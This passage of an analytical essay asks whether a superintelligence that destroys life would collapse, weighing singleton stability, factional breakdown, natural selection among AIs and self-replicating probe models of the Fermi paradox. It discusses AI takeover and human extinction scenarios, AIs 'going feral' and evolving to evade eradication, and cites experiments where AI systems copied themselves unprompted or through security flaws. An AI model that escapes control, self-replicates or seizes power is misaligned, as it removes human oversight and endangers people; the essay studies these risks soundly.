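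Finnveden and colleagues think natural disasters would be manageable too. A disaster could threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for a few years, and a well-prepared AI could have other sources of energy. The sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a few billion years, but the AI could have moved into space by then. They expect the eventual limits to be hostile aliens, the exhaustion of usable energy, or a universe-wide physical event that standard cosmology doesn't predict.

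They claim this sort of stability is feasible, not that we should expect it. They assume the institution starts with no serious military or economic rival and can make many AI systems that stay loyal to it. These systems would watch everyone else closely enough to stop them building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power, or leaving for unoccupied parts of space. Their loyalty matters because even perfect copies of a goal wouldn't help much if the systems reading them started working against each other.

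### Rulers that fall apart

Wolf Tivy, an editor at the magazine Palladium, argues in *God Hates Singletons* (2023) that a ruler who transforms the world undermines the assumptions behind its own values. Liberty was a fairly clear idea in eighteenth-century America, he says, but its own success has made it ambiguous and sometimes harmful.

A ruler also has to delegate. Armies, intelligence agencies and industries develop conflicting interests even when they agree about ultimate values, and Tivy expects the parts of a superintelligence to do the same. For example, a superintelligence that didn't know whether to rely on heavy industry or on self-replicating nanotechnology might have to build both on a large scale to find out. The two would then compete for space and resources. Since the superintelligence would have no outside enemy, nothing would force its factions to cooperate. If they went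 to war, they would lose any values that didn't help them win.

Yudkowsky's institute spent years trying to design an agent that would provably keep its values and cooperate with its own copies. Tivy says this work failed, and suspects it had to, because theorems by Gödel, Löb and Tarski limit what a formal system can prove or define about itself.

The theorems are weaker evidence than Tivy suggests. A system can work reliably without being able to prove that it will. Engineers can run a power station for decades without a proof that its software is perfect. His observations about institutions are more persuasive, since every large human organisation has had factions. But a superintelligence might be able to copy a loyal official a million times or read its officials' minds, which no human ruler could do. Tivy replies that the parts of the system would adapt to evade even a superintelligent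 dictator, and that if the dictator tried to keep track of everything itself, it would bring the conflict into its own mind.

Nobody has been able to test this on anything like a superintelligence. In the electricity game, the copies that drained the shared reserve each had their own household to supply, but a singleton could give all its copies the same goal.

Even if singletons always collapse, the machines can go on without them. Tivy predicts that no single ruler will last, and he expects a new ecosystem of competing machines with its own wars, politics and perhaps even religion. The machines might combine successful designs to make new ones, which he compares to sex. He also writes that if artificial general intelligence works, it will cause human extinction, so the fall of a single ruler would not save people.

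### Selection among machines

If no machine stayed in charge, natural selection might determine which machines lasted. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that selfish species usually have an advantage over those that are altruistic towards other species. He expects competition to favour AIs that pursue their own interests with little regard for people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, counts behaviour as selfish if it expands AIs' influence at people's expense. An AI could be selfish in this sense just by helping to develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for people to understand.

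The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in their paper *The Selfish Machine*, which Boudry (2025) summarised in an essay with the same title. They agree that AI models already meet the minimum conditions for natural selection, since they vary, inherit features from earlier versions, and succeed or fail partly because of those features. But dogs meet these conditions too, and breeders have made most of them friendly. Boudry thinks the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. AIs are domesticated as long as people decide which ones to develop and release, and people mostly want safe and helpful ones. He and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

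This reply would no longer apply if an AI killed everyone, because no humans would be left to act as breeders. Selection among the machines would then be blind, unless one of them controlled how all the others reproduced.

*Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, similarly distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises without anyone directing it. One of its examples of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved in Tierra, followed by parasites of those parasites.

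Müller and colleagues worry that people's breeding of AIs could turn into an ecosystem in which AIs evolve on their own. Selecting AIs for intelligence might make them better at escaping, whereas selecting cows for milk doesn't. If people then tried to wipe out the evolving AIs, the survivors would be those best at avoiding eradication, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind.

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than any person without becoming harder to control. He accepts that some AIs will probably go feral eventually, but he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs helping to hunt down feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though he acknowledges an important exception in our ancestors, who drove several species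 of large animals to extinction. He thinks feral AIs would be different because they would face domesticated AIs as well as people.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that breeders can only test how an AI behaves, so they could miss a rare but catastrophic failure. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, or made unauthorised copies by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that this isn't evolution yet. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but say that regulators need a way to measure when an AI has become able to evolve.

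This dispute is about whether evolution would make AIs dangerous to people, and neither side predicts that it would make the AIs die out. Evolution might even protect them from wireheading. Suppose an AI has 1,000 copies, and 999 of them rewrite their goals and become idle. If the remaining copy and its descendants double in number every year, they will outnumber the idle copies within ten years.

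The original goal might still be lost, though, because a machine that spends half its resources on paperclips will grow more slowly than one that spends everything on copying itself. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that if AIs are equally good at gaining power whatever they ultimately want, no goal gives much of an advantage. For example, a paperclip maker could put off making paperclips until it had beaten its rivals.

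Competition could still destroy all the machines if they fought a terrible enough war or used up something they all needed, as the animals did on the overgrazed pasture. But that is a further prediction, and natural selection doesn't guarantee it.

### Would sparing life have helped?

These failures support the self-defeat argument only if the destruction of life causes them. We can test whether it does by imagining that the AI had instead kept a large nature reserve, where some people lived but had no power over the machines.

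The reserve wouldn't stop the AI from wireheading. Menezes's puzzle has no living things in it, and the program finds the same shortcut with or without life outside it. The reserve wouldn't keep the AI's factions together either. They quarrel because they have no dangerous enemy in common, and people in a reserve wouldn't be one. Selection would be just as blind, because the people, though alive, would have lost control of the machines' reproduction. So worrying about any of these failures wouldn't give an AI a reason to spare us.

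The smile maximiser is a partial exception. Once it can never produce another smile, it neither loses nor gains anything by rewriting its goal. The agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* would leave its goal alone in that situation, since it changes itself only when it expects an improvement.

### The silent sky

If superintelligences that destroyed life could last and spread, we might expect to see some built by other civilisations. This is a version of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, describes what he considers the paradox's strongest form. A civilisation builds a probe that copies itself at each new star it reaches, and the copies do the same. They might explore the whole Milky Way in as little as ten million years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion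 years old, so a single civilisation anywhere in the galaxy could have sent probes here long ago.

A superintelligence that wanted resources would have a reason to send out such probes. Since we don't see any, perhaps these systems don't last.

One proposed explanation for the missing probes resembles the self-defeat argument. Copying errors might turn some probes into predators that take other probes apart for materials, which would keep the number of probes down. Forgan tested this with a model of 500 stars in the part of the galaxy most suitable for life. Each star had its own predator and prey populations, which followed the usual predator-prey equations, and probes travelled between neighbouring stars.

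When conditions were the same at every star, both populations eventually stabilized, after 200 to 400 million years in a run where few probes left each star. When conditions varied, the totals kept fluctuating. Many prey survived in every version, so Forgan called the explanation "weak at best".

*Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (Chen, Ni and Ong, 2022) suggests that it is even weaker. Forgan's predators could eat only other probes, but a mutant could probably still use the raw materials it was built to use. When Chen and colleagues added this food source to the equations, the predators wiped out the original probes and then multiplied about as fast as the originals would have. Other food had the same effect on the predators in the earlier example.

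The predators might not catch all of the original probes. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) points out that the predators would start later, from a single point inside the region the originals had already reached. If they travelled no faster than the originals, they couldn't overtake the outermost probes in every direction. The rates in these models are guesses, but some kind of machine survives and spreads in every model.

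So predatory probes don't explain the silence, and something else must. Superintelligences may break down, but how strongly the silence supports this depends on how many civilisations have built one. Suppose we start out thinking such systems are equally likely to last or fail, and assume we would have noticed any that lasted. If there was a 90% chance that somebody else in the galaxy had built one early enough, the silence should raise our confidence that they fail from 50% to about 91%. If the chance was only 1%, our confidence should rise only to 50.3%.

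Chen and colleagues cite an optimistic estimate of about 42,000 communicating civilisations in the Milky Way, and more conservative ones ranging from about one to on the order of a hundred. Nobody knows which estimate is closest to the truth, and we might be alone.

We could also easily have missed a probe. Forgan says one might be hidden in the outer solar system, although fewer and fewer hiding places remain. Others might still be on their way. People have been searching for less than a century, a short time compared with the hundreds of millions of years Forgan's simulated populations took to settle. Chen and colleagues wonder whether we would even recognise a sufficiently advanced probe.

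Another problem is that we could only observe from a planet that life-destroying probes had left alone. If they had reached Earth a billion years ago, humans would not have evolved to look for them.

A civilisation that got on well with its superintelligence could also have sent out probes, and we don't see those either. If only the destructive systems broke down, we would still need to explain the silence from the friendly ones.

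We also can't infer from the silence how soon a system failed. If a system killed its makers and ran for a million years on their planet before breaking down, the sky would look as empty to us as if it had broken down in its first week.
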